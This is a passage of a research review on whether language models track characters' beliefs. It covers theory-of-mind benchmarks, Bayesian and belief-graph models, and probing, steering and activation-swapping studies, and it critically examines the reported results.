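If the four ratings were 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the weights would be 0.50, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.06. These weights aren't the result of Bayes' rule, although they look like the probabilities in LaBToM. The language model is given the action both when it updates a hypothesis and when it rates that hypothesis, so the action counts twice. A full calculation would correct for this, but it needs probabilities that most commercial models don't provide.

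The ratings may also be unreliable. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) found that larger and more capable models update their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' rule. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (2026) reports that a model's updates are nearly Bayesian when obtained in some ways, but seem to follow a learned heuristic when obtained in others. The heuristic updates often did better on the task than exact Bayesian updates calculated from the model's own probabilities, which suggests that those probabilities describe the world poorly.

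Kim and colleagues gave the finished trace and the original story to the language model, which then answered questions. They used a version of ToMi with more varied wording, and scored FANToM strictly, counting a conversation only if every answer about it was right:

| Correct (%) | Model alone | Chain of thought | Thought-tracing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reworded ToMi | 59.5 | 67.0 | 76.0 | 74.3 |
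| GPT-4o, FANToM | 11.1 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4o, MMToM-QA | 56.5 | 56.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reworded ToMi | 57.3 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, FANToM | 0.0 | 11.3 | 9.4 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMToM-QA | 47.0 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 58.0 |

The paper claims that thought-tracing improved every model on every test, but Llama's score on MMToM-QA fell by three points. At least one of GPT-4o's chain-of-thought scores on the same test must also be wrong, because the paper gives 82.3% for belief questions, 56.1% for goal questions, and an average of 56.0%, which is lower than both. If the separate scores are right, the average is about 69%, and plain chain of thought did as well as the best version with thought-tracing.

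Most of the benefit on ToMi came from noting what the character perceives. Without that step, GPT-4o lost 16.2 of the 16.5 points it had gained. When all hypotheses got equal weights, it lost only 4.2 points on ToMi and none on FANToM. In ToMi stories, what a character saw usually determines what they believe, so there is little uncertainty for the weights to represent.

Weights should matter more for MMToM-QA's questions about goals. However, thought-tracing on its own lowered scores on these questions for all four models that Kim and colleagues tested, but raised them on belief questions. When a character kept seeing an object without taking it, the models often guessed that the character wanted it. GPT-4o made the same mistake with PDDL-Mind's record of Karen and the chips in the microwave. Inverse planning would favor the opposite conclusion, because someone who wanted the chips would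 probably have taken them.

A belief trace from this method describes the character. Like a chain of thought, it is an intermediate representation only if the model's answer depends on it.

### Beliefs that affect one another

*Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (Chen, Cova and colleagues, 2026) models how the beliefs of someone deciding whether to flee a wildfire affect one another. For example, a resident who thinks their home is in danger may also come to think that they could be injured. Each node in the graph is a belief that the resident may or may not hold, rather than a person or object as in SymbolicToM, and the edges describe how strongly beliefs reinforce or suppress each other.

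With six beliefs, there are 64 combinations of held and unheld ones. The probability of a combination is:

P(b₁, …, b₆) ∝ exp(Σ φᵢ(bᵢ) + Σ φᵢⱼ(bᵢ, bⱼ))

The first sum contains a term for each belief, and the second contains a term for each of the fifteen pairs. Suppose there are only two beliefs, and the only nonzero term adds 1 when someone holds both. Someone who doesn't hold the first belief then has a 50% chance of holding the second, and someone who does has a 73% chance.

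The terms for single beliefs depend on what the resident probably believed before, and they change as the resident receives new information, such as a warning. Trained weights convert a language model's activations into values for these terms. Another network predicts the resident's next action from the probabilities of the six beliefs.

The training data contain what residents learned and did, but not what they believed. The model therefore has to find beliefs that make the actions probable:

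objective = E[log P(action | beliefs)] − KL(beliefs inferred with the action ‖ beliefs predicted without it)

The first term is higher when the inferred beliefs predict the action well. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far those beliefs depart from those the model would predict without using the action. Without this penalty, the model could infer whatever beliefs best fit each action.

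Chen and colleagues used surveys of people affected by wildfires, including the Kincade Fire in California and the Marshall Fire in Colorado. Using Qwen3-8B, their method predicted 84.4% of intermediate actions and 91.6% of final decisions on whether to evacuate. AutoToM, which isn't trained on such data, got 38.6% and 69.6%. Direct prompting got 28.0% and 68.9%, and its scores on the final decision exactly match those from predicting the more common outcome for everyone. Some of the method's advantage may come from training on residents' actions rather than from its belief graph.

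The surveys also asked residents how strongly they had held each belief, which allowed a more direct test. The rank correlations between these answers and the model's estimates ranged from 0.18 to 0.41, so the model recovered individual beliefs only roughly. It did better at identifying which beliefs tend to go together, with a correlation of 0.66 across the fifteen pairs. When the researchers removed the links between beliefs or the dependence on earlier beliefs, this correlation fell, but the estimates of individual beliefs remained about as accurate.

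When the prompts described the resident in the third person instead of the first, the correlation for pairs fell to 0.41, although the model still predicted 84.4% of intermediate actions. Accurate predictions of people's actions are therefore weak evidence that the model has the right links between their beliefs.

These graphs are meant to explain the residents' behavior. Chen and colleagues found that changing the inferred beliefs changed the predicted actions, but their model computes actions from beliefs, so this result doesn't establish that the same beliefs caused the residents to leave, or that the language model would reason this way on its own.

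### Are explicit beliefs necessary to predict people?

*Are explicit belief representations necessary?* (Pan and Bergen, 2025) compares language models with a Bayesian model that has a variable for a speaker's belief. In one example, Paul asks, "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?", and the task is to judge how certain Paul is that Julian does. People usually infer that Paul believes it if he says "know", but less so if he says "think". They also consider what they know about Julian, and find it more likely that he dances salsa if he is Cuban than if he is German.

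The Bayesian model belongs to the Rational Speech Act framework, which treats conversation as speakers and listeners reasoning about each other. It has three parts:

1. A literal listener assumes that Paul's belief in the statement exceeds a threshold that depends on the verb.
2. A speaker prefers wording that would lead this listener to the right belief, and avoids the extra effort of negations and embedded clauses.
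3. A pragmatic listener combines what the speaker's choice of words suggests with what they already thought likely.

If b is Paul's belief and u is what he says, the third part is:

P(b | u) ∝ P(u | b) × m + P(b) × (1 − m)

P(u | b) is the probability that a speaker with belief b would choose the words u. The term m is the probability that Paul is asking about John's state of mind rather than about Julian. If Paul seems to be asking indirectly whether Julian dances salsa, m is low, and the listener relies more on prior knowledge. The model has a variable for what Paul believes but none for what John believes.

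Pan and Bergen asked GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o for the same ratings that people had given in an earlier experiment. All three models, like people, rated the statements as more likely when the background fact supported them. The researchers then tested how well each language model's ratings predicted the human ones, and whether adding the Bayesian model's predictions improved the fit. The Bayesian model captured the variation in people's answers better than the language models did. Pan and Bergen conclude that explicit belief representations "might be necessary" for humanlike inferences of this kind.

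The comparison favors the Bayesian model in some ways, because its three free parameters were estimated from people's ratings of similar sentences, while the language models were given only prompts. The comparison also covers just two verbs, "know" and "think", and the language models are now old. When asked what the speaker *believes* instead of what they are *certain* of, GPT-4 came closer to people in its use of background facts but no longer captured the differences between verbs.

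Even a fairer comparison couldn't establish that explicit beliefs are necessary. It could show that one model with a belief variable predicts people's responses better than certain language models, but another model without such a variable might do better than both. Also, the language models lack explicit beliefs only in the sense that nobody built in a variable for them. They may have learned to represent Paul's belief in their activations, but we can't determine this from their ratings alone.

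## What do written-out beliefs reveal about the errors models make?

A model can correctly answer that Alice will look for the celery in the basket and still be wrong about what Bob thinks. A wrong answer is hard to interpret because the model may have missed an event, attributed the wrong belief to Alice, or identified her belief but failed to use it. Researchers have tried to distinguish these errors by having models write out the characters' beliefs and comparing these with the models' answers or actions.

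### Scoring every belief in a story

*OmniToM*, a benchmark from May 2026, scores all the beliefs a model writes out for a story. In its opening example, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. The model correctly answers that Bob will look in the box, but its list of beliefs is wrong about what Bob thinks Alice thinks. Bob missed the move, so he should expect Alice to believe the ball is still in the box.

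The test has two stages. The model first lists the facts that the story narrates and the beliefs of each character. It then receives a reference list and gives every entry seven labels. The last column below applies the definitions to Bob's belief that the ball is in the box:

| Label | Possible values | Bob's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 0 (a narrated fact) to 3 | 1 |
| Truth status | True, false, unknown | False |
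| Knowledge access | Private, shared, public | Private |
| Representation | Explicit (stated), implicit (inferred) | Implicit |
| Content type | Location, physical state, identity or relation, knowledge, desire or intention, emotion, trait or value, action or event | Location |
| Mental source | Narration, perception, memory, testimony, inference, imagination, unknown | Memory |
| Context | Deceptive, temporal, counterfactual, neutral | Temporal, because the belief is out of date |

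Some of these labels are debatable. Bob saw Alice put the ball in the box, so the source could also be perception. Alice presumably knows what Bob believes, so the information is arguably shared.

The benchmark has 895 stories and 22,343 labeled entries. Annotating them by hand would have taken too long, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists and labels. On 21 other stories that people had annotated, Claude's labels were 94.4% correct, but its lists scored only 72.9 out of 100. GPT-5 checks whether two differently worded beliefs match, and agreed with human judges in 87.8% of cases.

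The score for a list, called F1, combines precision P, the share of the model's entries that match the reference, with recall R, the share of reference entries that the model found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In one story, Xiao Hong wants a bigger office that a colleague, Xiao Li, occupies. All six entries in a model's list match the reference, including Xiao Hong's belief that Xiao Li might leave if persuaded. However, the model misses one of the reference's six entries, which is that the two are colleagues. Precision is therefore 1, recall is 5/6, and F1 is about 0.91.

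These are the results for six of the nine models that wrote lists, all from 2024 or 2025. The last column gives their scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions about the same stories:

| Model | F1, all entries | Narrated facts | 1st-order beliefs | 2nd order and above | Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.6 | 78.5 | 52.9 | 54.9 | 80.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.0 | 81.1 | 48.0 | 48.9 | 54.0 |
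| Mistral Small 24B | 56.5 | 86.1 | 42.3 | 50.0 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.8 | 80.8 | 51.5 | 46.5 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 51.6 | 78.9 | 38.8 | 45.1 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2 | 54.1 | 45.0 | 31.4 | 60.8 |

All nine models found narrated facts more reliably than beliefs. Part of this difference may come from the test, because a story narrates a fixed set of facts but supports many possible beliefs, and a model can leave out a belief that seems too obvious to write down. The scores also depend on the judge. They rose by 14 to 19 points when Llama 3.3 70B replaced GPT-5, although the ranking hardly changed.

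The labels are easier to interpret, because every model labels the same entries. Knowledge access was among the hardest to label. The best model got 74.6% of these labels right, compared with 50% for always choosing the most common one. In the false-belief stories, GPT-5 labeled the order correctly for 99.9% of entries but knowledge access for only 58.1%. This suggests models have trouble tracking who shares which information, though some of the disagreement may come from borderline cases like Bob's.

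A model can write good lists of characters' beliefs and still answer questions poorly, or the reverse. Gemma 3 27B ranked second at writing lists and last at answering questions. For some stories, a model answered every question correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while that character was absent.

### Belief records of real conversations

Conversations, unlike most stories, have no narrator, so an annotator has to infer events from what people say. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz used recordings of pairs of people searching a building. A searcher walked through it while a director, using a map with mistakes, gave instructions over an audio link. Three language models read the transcripts of six dialogues and updated a record of both people's beliefs, goals and commitments after each of the 1,142 utterances. Two students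 made the same kind of record from the transcripts, and later made a reference record with the help of video from the searcher's head camera.

Language models then counted the mismatches with the reference. These are the sums for all six dialogues:

| Type of mismatch | o3-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher and director hold opposite beliefs | 181 | 931 | 813 | 958 |
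| Missing update | 394 | 930 | 1 | 383 |
| Belief that the reference neither confirms nor contradicts | 645 | 1,510 | 446 | 233 |
| Wrong belief | 18 | 25 | 5 | 3 |

These counts can't be used to rank the annotators, because each model judged its own record and Claude judged the students'. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the reported mismatches for one dialogue by hand and confirmed 88% of those o3-mini reported, but only 52% of those Claude reported for the students. The first type may not be an annotator error, because the director's map was wrong in places and the two people could really have disagreed.

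The fairest comparison is between Claude's record and the students', because Claude judged both. It found 1,510 unsupported beliefs in its own record and 233 in theirs, so the models probably add beliefs that sound plausible but have no basis in the dialogue. For example, a record may list following the director's directions as the searcher's goal at a point where the reference has no new goal. We can't tell from the study whether such errors begin with a misunderstood event or a wrong inference about someone's mind. Some mismatches are neither kind of error, because they depend on things that only the video shows.

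### Stating a belief and using it

A model can also identify a belief correctly and then fail to use it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) measures this with 1,147 two-sentence stories, including the one about Mary and her mouldy crisps. Each story comes with three questions. In Mary's case, the model is asked whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

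The stories avoid words such as "see" and "notice", so a model has to work out for itself that nobody can look through a closed can. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 appears in a later version of the paper:

| Correct answers (%) | Awareness | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
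| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-4o scored 15.3% on judgments, which is too low to be the result of guessing. It consistently called people unreasonable for not acting on information they didn't have.

Gu and colleagues then repeated the behavior and judgment questions with the model's own answer about awareness included in the prompt. This reminder raised GPT-4o's behavior score from 49.5% to 82.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. On judgments, Claude improved from 24.9% to 84.1%, but GPT-4o reached only 42.2%. The models could therefore use the belief in many cases where they hadn't done so without the reminder.

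Telling the models to think step by step helped less. In one story, a neighbor sees Emily carrying a toolbox and does not know that it contains a venomous snake. GPT-4o reasoned about what the neighbor would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that the snake was there, and concluded that the neighbor would call animal control. The written reasoning contains an attribution error. GPT-4o gave the neighbor the reader's knowledge because it did not first consider what the neighbor knew. From the answer alone, this would look like a failure to apply a belief, because GPT-4o nearly always recognises that people in these stories lack the crucial information.

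In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested whether three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters lack the ability to apply beliefs or have it but fail to use it. On SimpleToM, Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4% on awareness, 28.9% on behavior and 26.2% on judgments. The reminder raised its behavior score to 63.2%, and adding brief training on one answered question from the same family of scenarios raised it to 69.7%.

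Putting the answered question in the prompt without any training raised the behavior score to 66.0%, but the judgment score fell to 14.0%. So helping a model use a belief in one way doesn't necessarily help it use the belief in another. Saxena and colleagues also caution that the improvements don't prove the model already had the knowledge it needed, since the answered questions may have supplied some of it.

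The gap also varies with the test. For the same Llama model, Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1% on awareness, 38.5% on behavior and 54.6% on judgments, so the size of the gap probably depends on how researchers ask and score the questions. On OpenToM, which has longer stories with several characters, Saxena and colleagues found a gap of at most 8.5 points. On DynToM, which covers how mental states change over several scenes, Qwen2.5-7B did 7.3 points better when reasoning about the changes than when identifying the states.

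### Acting on what a teammate believes

In these tests, the model answers questions about a character. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026), it instead plays a game with a teammate, B, against C and D. Players put objects in containers, move them, and leave or enter the room. The model then learns which player will have to name the contents of a certain container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the player answers, the model can tell or ask a player something for a half-point penalty, or pass without a penalty.

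When B has to answer a question about what is in a container, the model should tell B only if B would otherwise get it wrong. In one scene, C puts an orange in the bag, B leaves, and then C leaves. Nobody has touched the orange since B saw it, so the model should pass instead of telling B. Claude Opus 4.6 passed when it used extended reasoning, but paid to tell B about the orange when it didn't.

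In a control experiment, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. One line might be that B believes the bag contains an orange. These are the average scores of seven capable models without extended reasoning, where always choosing the same action would give 50%:

| What the model has to distinguish | Story (%) | List (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether B knows the contents or has a false belief | 89.3 | 98.1 |
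| Whether B's belief is true or false | 64.3 | 97.4 |
| Whether the model's own information is current or may be out of date | 53.2 | 91.9 |

Six of the seven models also answered direct questions about the original stories. When B had a false belief, 99.7% of the models' answers correctly named the object B believed was in the container.

The 99.7% comes only from scenes in which B is wrong, so it doesn't by itself show that the models identify false beliefs and then can't act on them. Without extended reasoning, models seem to have gone wrong mostly in scenes where B is right, by telling B something B already believed. GPT-5.2 was an exception, scoring 98.3% on the true-or-false task, while the other six models scored between 53% and 63%.

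The simple rule of telling B whenever B ends up outside the room would produce a similar pattern. In the first task, B is inside when B knows the contents and outside when B has a false belief, so the rule always works. In the second task, B is outside in every scene, so the rule works only half the time. The models may have responded to B's absence without accounting for whether anything changed while B was away.

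Ackerman concludes that the models are weak at tracking what people know in a form usable for reasoning. The list shows that they can choose the right action when given the beliefs. However, like PDDL-Mind's record, it removes several difficulties at once, including the need to realise that B's belief matters. One could separate these difficulties by asking the model what B believes and then letting it act with its answer in view, as in the SimpleToM reminder.

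The models did worst when they had to recognise that they did not know something. After leaving a room while other people stayed behind, they usually acted as if they knew what was in the container. Even when asked directly whether they knew for certain, they answered correctly only 61.5% of the time.

### Do a model's attributions fit together?

In Bayesian theory of mind, a single model of behavior predicts people's actions and, run in reverse, infers their beliefs and goals. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o's answers in the two directions agree. In the test, John stands next to a closed box, fifty steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. John has beliefs about what is in them, and he likes apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o predicted which container he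 would go to for all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and desires.

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate from these predictions what GPT-4o should infer when it sees John act. Suppose John believes that the apples are in the box and the oranges are in the basket. With made-up numbers, GPT-4o might predict that he goes to the box with probability 0.9 if he likes only apples, 0.9 if he likes both, and 0.1 if he likes only oranges. If the three preferences are equally likely at first and John goes to the box, GPT-4o should infer a 47% chance that he likes only apples, 47% that he likes both, and 5% that he likes only oranges.

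A model can pass the test without giving humanlike answers. For example, it would pass if it expected people to avoid the fruit they like and also inferred that someone who walks away from the apples likes them.

GPT-4o's inferences didn't correlate positively with the calculated ones in one setting. In an equivalent setting with two film screenings, the correlation was 0.57 for desires, 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 for both together. A more lenient test checked whether GPT-4o would predict the original action from the beliefs or desires it had inferred. In the film setting, it did so in 81% to 89% of cases. However, wrong inferences can also pass this test, because there are only two actions and many states of mind lead to each.

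*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) reports failures on both tests and concludes that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated. The correlation of 0.57 for desires in the film setting is too high for the two to be unrelated. The evidence against coherence is much stronger for beliefs.

These results are limited evidence about newer models, because Muchovej and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, which answered without extended reasoning. Their method also requires the probabilities of individual words, which not every developer makes available. Imran and colleagues found that more capable models update their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' rule in other tasks, so a newer model might do better here too. Incoherence between a model's prediction and its inference also doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

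### Which step goes wrong?

If a model has followed the events but gives a character the wrong belief, the error must lie in attribution. In the clearest case, Ackerman found that GPT-4o mini correctly named B's false belief only 16% of the time. Whenever it was wrong, it named what was really in the container, so it had kept track of the object but attributed its own information to B.

More capable models rarely make this mistake when asked directly, but tracking beliefs may still be harder for them than tracking events. The scores of models without extended reasoning hardly changed when Ackerman added irrelevant events to the game, but fell when he added events that changed what someone knew or believed. But the removal tests with PDDL-Mind suggest that much of its benefit comes from turning the story into a list of events, so event tracking probably matters more in some tests than in others.

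Researchers can show that a model can't apply a belief only by giving it the right beliefs and checking whether it still fails. Several weaker models still fail. Ackerman gave the list of beliefs to the seven weakest models still available, and their average on the true-or-false task rose only from 42.9% to 50.2%. One of them, Qwen3-Next-80B, fell from 40% to 0%, apparently because it misread the list as an answer key. On DynToM, Saxena and colleagues supplied tables with the correct mental states. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 35.7% to 42.2%, and gpt-oss-20B from 13.0% to 14.5%, which is close to chance on questions with seven or eight options.

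Many other errors could belong to more than one step. If a belief is missing from a model's list in *OmniToM*, the model may have overlooked it or just not written it down. Writing beliefs out can also introduce errors, as when GPT-3.5 favored formulas that came out TRUE. In SimpleToM, a model that would have answered the awareness question correctly may never consider awareness when predicting behavior, which could be called a failure of attribution or of application.

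Extended reasoning doesn't always prevent such errors. It brought the best models close to perfect scores in Ackerman's game, but GPT-5, which also reasons before it answers, answered only 64.4% of the behavior questions in SimpleToM correctly. This is probably because the game's rules explain that players outside the room don't know what happens inside, while SimpleToM stories don't draw attention to what anyone knows.

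## What inside the model corresponds to a character's belief?

When GPT-4o predicted that Emily's neighbor would call animal control about the snake, it may never have computed what the neighbor knew, or it may have computed this and not used it. The written answers can't show which happened, but the activations might. Researchers can inspect activations only in models whose weights are public, so they have studied those, mostly ones from 2023 and 2024.

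A language model represents each word or word fragment in a text as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier words to later ones. After the last layer, the model uses the numbers for the final word to predict the next one.

### Reading a belief with a probe

To train a probe, researchers run the model on many stories with known labels, such as whether a character believes a certain statement. They record the activations at one place in the network and fit a formula that predicts the label from those activations. If the formula also works on new stories, the activations contain the information in a form the formula can use.

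Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) did this with Mistral-7B-Instruct and stories from BigToM. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Each version ends with a statement about what the pitcher contains, which gives four combinations:

| Did Noor see the swap? | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
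|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat milk | No | No |
| No | Almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | Oat milk | No | Yes |

They trained one probe to predict the third column and another to predict the fourth, separately for every attention head:

P(yes) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the head's output at the end of the statement, w and b are the fitted weights, and σ converts any number into a probability.

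The probe could use many heads, in all but the first layers, to predict whether the statement was true. It did no better than chance at predicting what Noor believed from most heads, but was right over 80% of the time with a group in the middle layers.

This difference makes sense because the truth of the statement depends only on which milk it names, while Noor's belief also depends on whether she saw the swap. The probe only adds up weighted numbers, so if a head encoded these two facts separately, the probe could get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. The best heads reached 80%, so they probably contained the result of combining the facts, and the probe probably did not compute the belief itself.

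*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* cites a similar pattern from *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, a 2024 study by Bortoletto and colleagues. Their probes detected the true state in the earliest layers and the character's belief only at intermediate depth.

More powerful probes are harder to interpret. In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) used a second copy of the model as the probe. They ran the first copy on a negotiation, inserted its activations from one layer into the second copy, and asked the second copy what each negotiator wanted, believed and intended. With Llama-3-8B, the second copy's answers about the first negotiator's beliefs were correct in 24% of cases when the activations came from layer 0, 25% from layer 2, 12% from layer 10 and 9% from layer 24.

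Li and colleagues conclude that models encode mental states mainly in their early layers. But activations in the first layer are still close to the words, and the second copy of the model has many layers of its own to work out the answer. The result may show only that the model can infer beliefs from a text, which we could learn by asking it. An ordinary probe also did best in early layers, but negotiators often say what they want, so the probe may have picked up their words.

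### Steering along a direction

A probe's weights define a direction in the activations. Moving the activations along this direction raises the probe's estimated probability that, for instance, Noor believes the statement. If the model uses the same information, its answers should change too.

Zhu and colleagues tested this by adding a multiple of the direction to the output of the most informative heads while the model answered questions. They tried four directions on Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. "Both" is the share of stories for which the model got both versions right:

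| Correct answers (%): true belief / false belief / both | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 95 / 33 / 31 | 73 / 47 / 37 |
| Random direction | 97 / 33 / 32 | 72 / 49 / 40 |
| Toward "the character believes it" | 96 / 30 / 29 | 73 / 50 / 42 |
| Away from "it is true" | 84 / 49 / 41 | 65 / 46 / 44 |
| Toward "the character believes it, and it is false" | 85 / 66 / 58 | 63 / 74 / 38 |

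Steering along the direction for the character's belief alone had very little effect. The last direction, from a probe that predicted truth and belief together, doubled Mistral's score on false-belief questions. It also raised the share of stories where Mistral got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right from 31% to 58%, so it didn't just replace one kind of error with another. In DeepSeek, it mostly did replace one with the other, since the score rose 27 points on false beliefs and fell 10 on true ones, while the share with both right rose by one point. Steering seems to have made DeepSeek favor the answer that the character is mistaken, whether or not the story supports it.

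The direction that worked for belief questions also affected other tasks. It raised Mistral's false-belief score from 30% to 40% when the model had to predict an action, and from 22% to 38% when it had to infer a belief from an action. On the second task, however, its true-belief score fell from 91% to 73%.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, look for shared mechanisms over a wider range of tasks. Across 48 models, scores on theory-of-mind tests correlated at 0.68 with scores on pragmatics, the understanding of what people mean beyond their literal words. Tsvilodub and colleagues then searched for units that respond differently to stories about mental states than to control stories, and report "suggestive evidence" that models use some of the same machinery for both abilities. This method shows which units matter for a task, but not what they represent.

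Li and colleagues also call their method steering, but they train the early layers of the first copy until the second copy gives the right answers about mental states, rather than adding a fixed direction. Human judges then rated how well the model's replies in negotiations took the other person's mental state into account, and the average rating rose from 0.165 to 0.485 on a scale from 0 to 1. The training used the correct answers, so the model may have learned something new, which makes this weak evidence about what it represented before.

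### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

Steering can establish that a direction affects the answer, but not the steps by which the model gets there. To test a proposed series of steps, researchers use a method called causal abstraction:

1. They write down an algorithm that would give the model's answers, including its intermediate results.
2. They guess where in the network the model stores each intermediate result.
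3. They run the model on an original story and on an altered one. They then repeat the original run, but with the activations at that place copied from the altered run.
4. They make the same swap in the algorithm, replacing one intermediate result with its value from the altered story, and work out what the answer should now be.
5. They count how often the model gives that answer. The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy.

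A swap is particularly informative if the algorithm predicts an answer that the model would not give for either story alone. If the model then gives that answer, the swap is unlikely to have simply carried over the altered story's answer. Even a good match is limited evidence for the algorithm, since other algorithms may fit the same swaps.

### How a model finds what Carla believes

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) applied this method to CausalToM, a set of stories they wrote for the purpose. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model is instructed to say what one of them believes a container holds, or to answer "unknown" if that person has no belief about it.

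The researchers needed models that could do the task reliably, but most of the 15 they tried could not. They chose Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which each scored above 80% both with and without statements about who can see whom. Each swap experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly.

The proposed algorithm relies on ordering identifiers, which mark whether something is the first or second of its kind. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object and beer the first drink. Carla, the cup and coffee are each second. Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model would proceed like this:

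1. **Bind.** At the word "coffee", the model stores the identifiers of the character and the object that go with it ("second character, second object"), together with the drink's own identifier ("second drink"). It does the same for Bob, the bottle and the beer.
2. **Make a pointer.** When it reads the question, it copies the identifiers of Carla and the cup to the end of the text.
3. **Find the drink's identifier.** It looks for the place in the story where it stored the same pair and retrieves "second drink".
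4. **Find the word.** It looks for the drink with that identifier and retrieves "coffee".

Steps 3 and 4 are both lookbacks. In a lookback, the model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside other information that may be needed later. The second copy, the pointer, goes to the place where that other information is needed. Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn to do this because the story comes before the question.

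Attention heads can carry out the matching. A head computes a list of numbers q, the query, from the later word and a list k, the key, from each earlier word. The amount of information it copies from an earlier word depends on how well the two match:

weight ∝ exp(q · k / √d)

Here d is the length of the lists. If the pointer's query closely matches the address's key, the head copies mostly from that place.

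To test the last step, Prakash and colleagues used an altered story with new drinks and with the characters and containers in the opposite order. For example, Carla might first fill her cup with tea, and Bob might then fill his bottle with water. The answer in the altered story is "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the activations at the very end of the altered prompt into the original run, one layer at a time.

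Copying from any layer after 56 changed Llama-3-70B's answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the activations contain the word itself. Copying from layers 34 to 52 consistently changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong in the original story and doesn't appear in the altered one. The algorithm predicts this because the copied pointer refers to the first drink, which is beer in the original story.

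Other swaps tested the earlier steps in the same model:

| Activations swapped | Layers with the clearest effect | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The two drink words, taken from a story with the sentences in the opposite order | 33–38 | To the other drink |
| The names and containers, with the drink words held fixed | 20–34 | To the other drink |
| The names and containers, with nothing held fixed | None | Little change |

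The last two rows both involve swapping the identifiers of the names and containers. The swap alone should change both the pointer and the address, so they still match and the answer stays the same. If the drink words keep their old activations, only the pointer changes, and the model should retrieve the other drink, as both Llama models and Qwen did.

However, this algorithm isn't specific to beliefs. It would also answer "What did Carla put in the cup?", which is about an event. Nobody in these stories is mistaken, since each container gets only one drink, and a character is either right about it or has no belief about it. The published pseudocode also has no step for when no stored pair matches the pointer, so it doesn't explain how the model answers "unknown" when asked what Carla believes is in the bottle.

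### When one character can see the other

Beliefs matter more once the story adds "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Bob should now believe the cup contains coffee, although he didn't fill it.

Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback to handle a sentence about who can see whom. The model creates an identifier at that sentence. One copy stays there as an address, and another moves to the question as a pointer. The model then uses the pointer to retrieve information about the observed character.

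They tested this with pairs of stories that differ in whether the character in the question can see the other one. They copied activations from the story in which the character can see into the one in which they can't, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink:

- Copying only the sentence about who can see whom worked from layer 10 to layer 23.
- Copying only the question and the words after it worked from layer 31.
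- Copying both worked from layer 10 onward.

Between layers 24 and 30, swapping only one part was not enough. This is expected if one part holds the address and the other holds the pointer, because swapping only one would leave them mismatched.

It is less clear what the pointer retrieves. The effect weakened when the researchers prevented the sentence about who can see whom from drawing on earlier sentences. They therefore suspect that the pointer retrieves the observed character's ordering identifier, which the model could use to find what that character did. With only two characters, they couldn't distinguish this from other possibilities.

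In stories with three characters and three containers, all three models succeeded when no character could see any other, and swaps in Qwen gave the same results as before. None of the models consistently succeeded when some characters could see others.

Unlike CausalToM, BigToM includes false beliefs. In a smaller set of experiments on BigToM with Llama-3-70B, Prakash and colleagues swapped the sentence stating whether the character noticed a change. The model's answer switched between the old and new states of affairs, and the effects appeared in similar layers to those in CausalToM. They call this evidence preliminary because BigToM stories are hard to alter one detail at a time.

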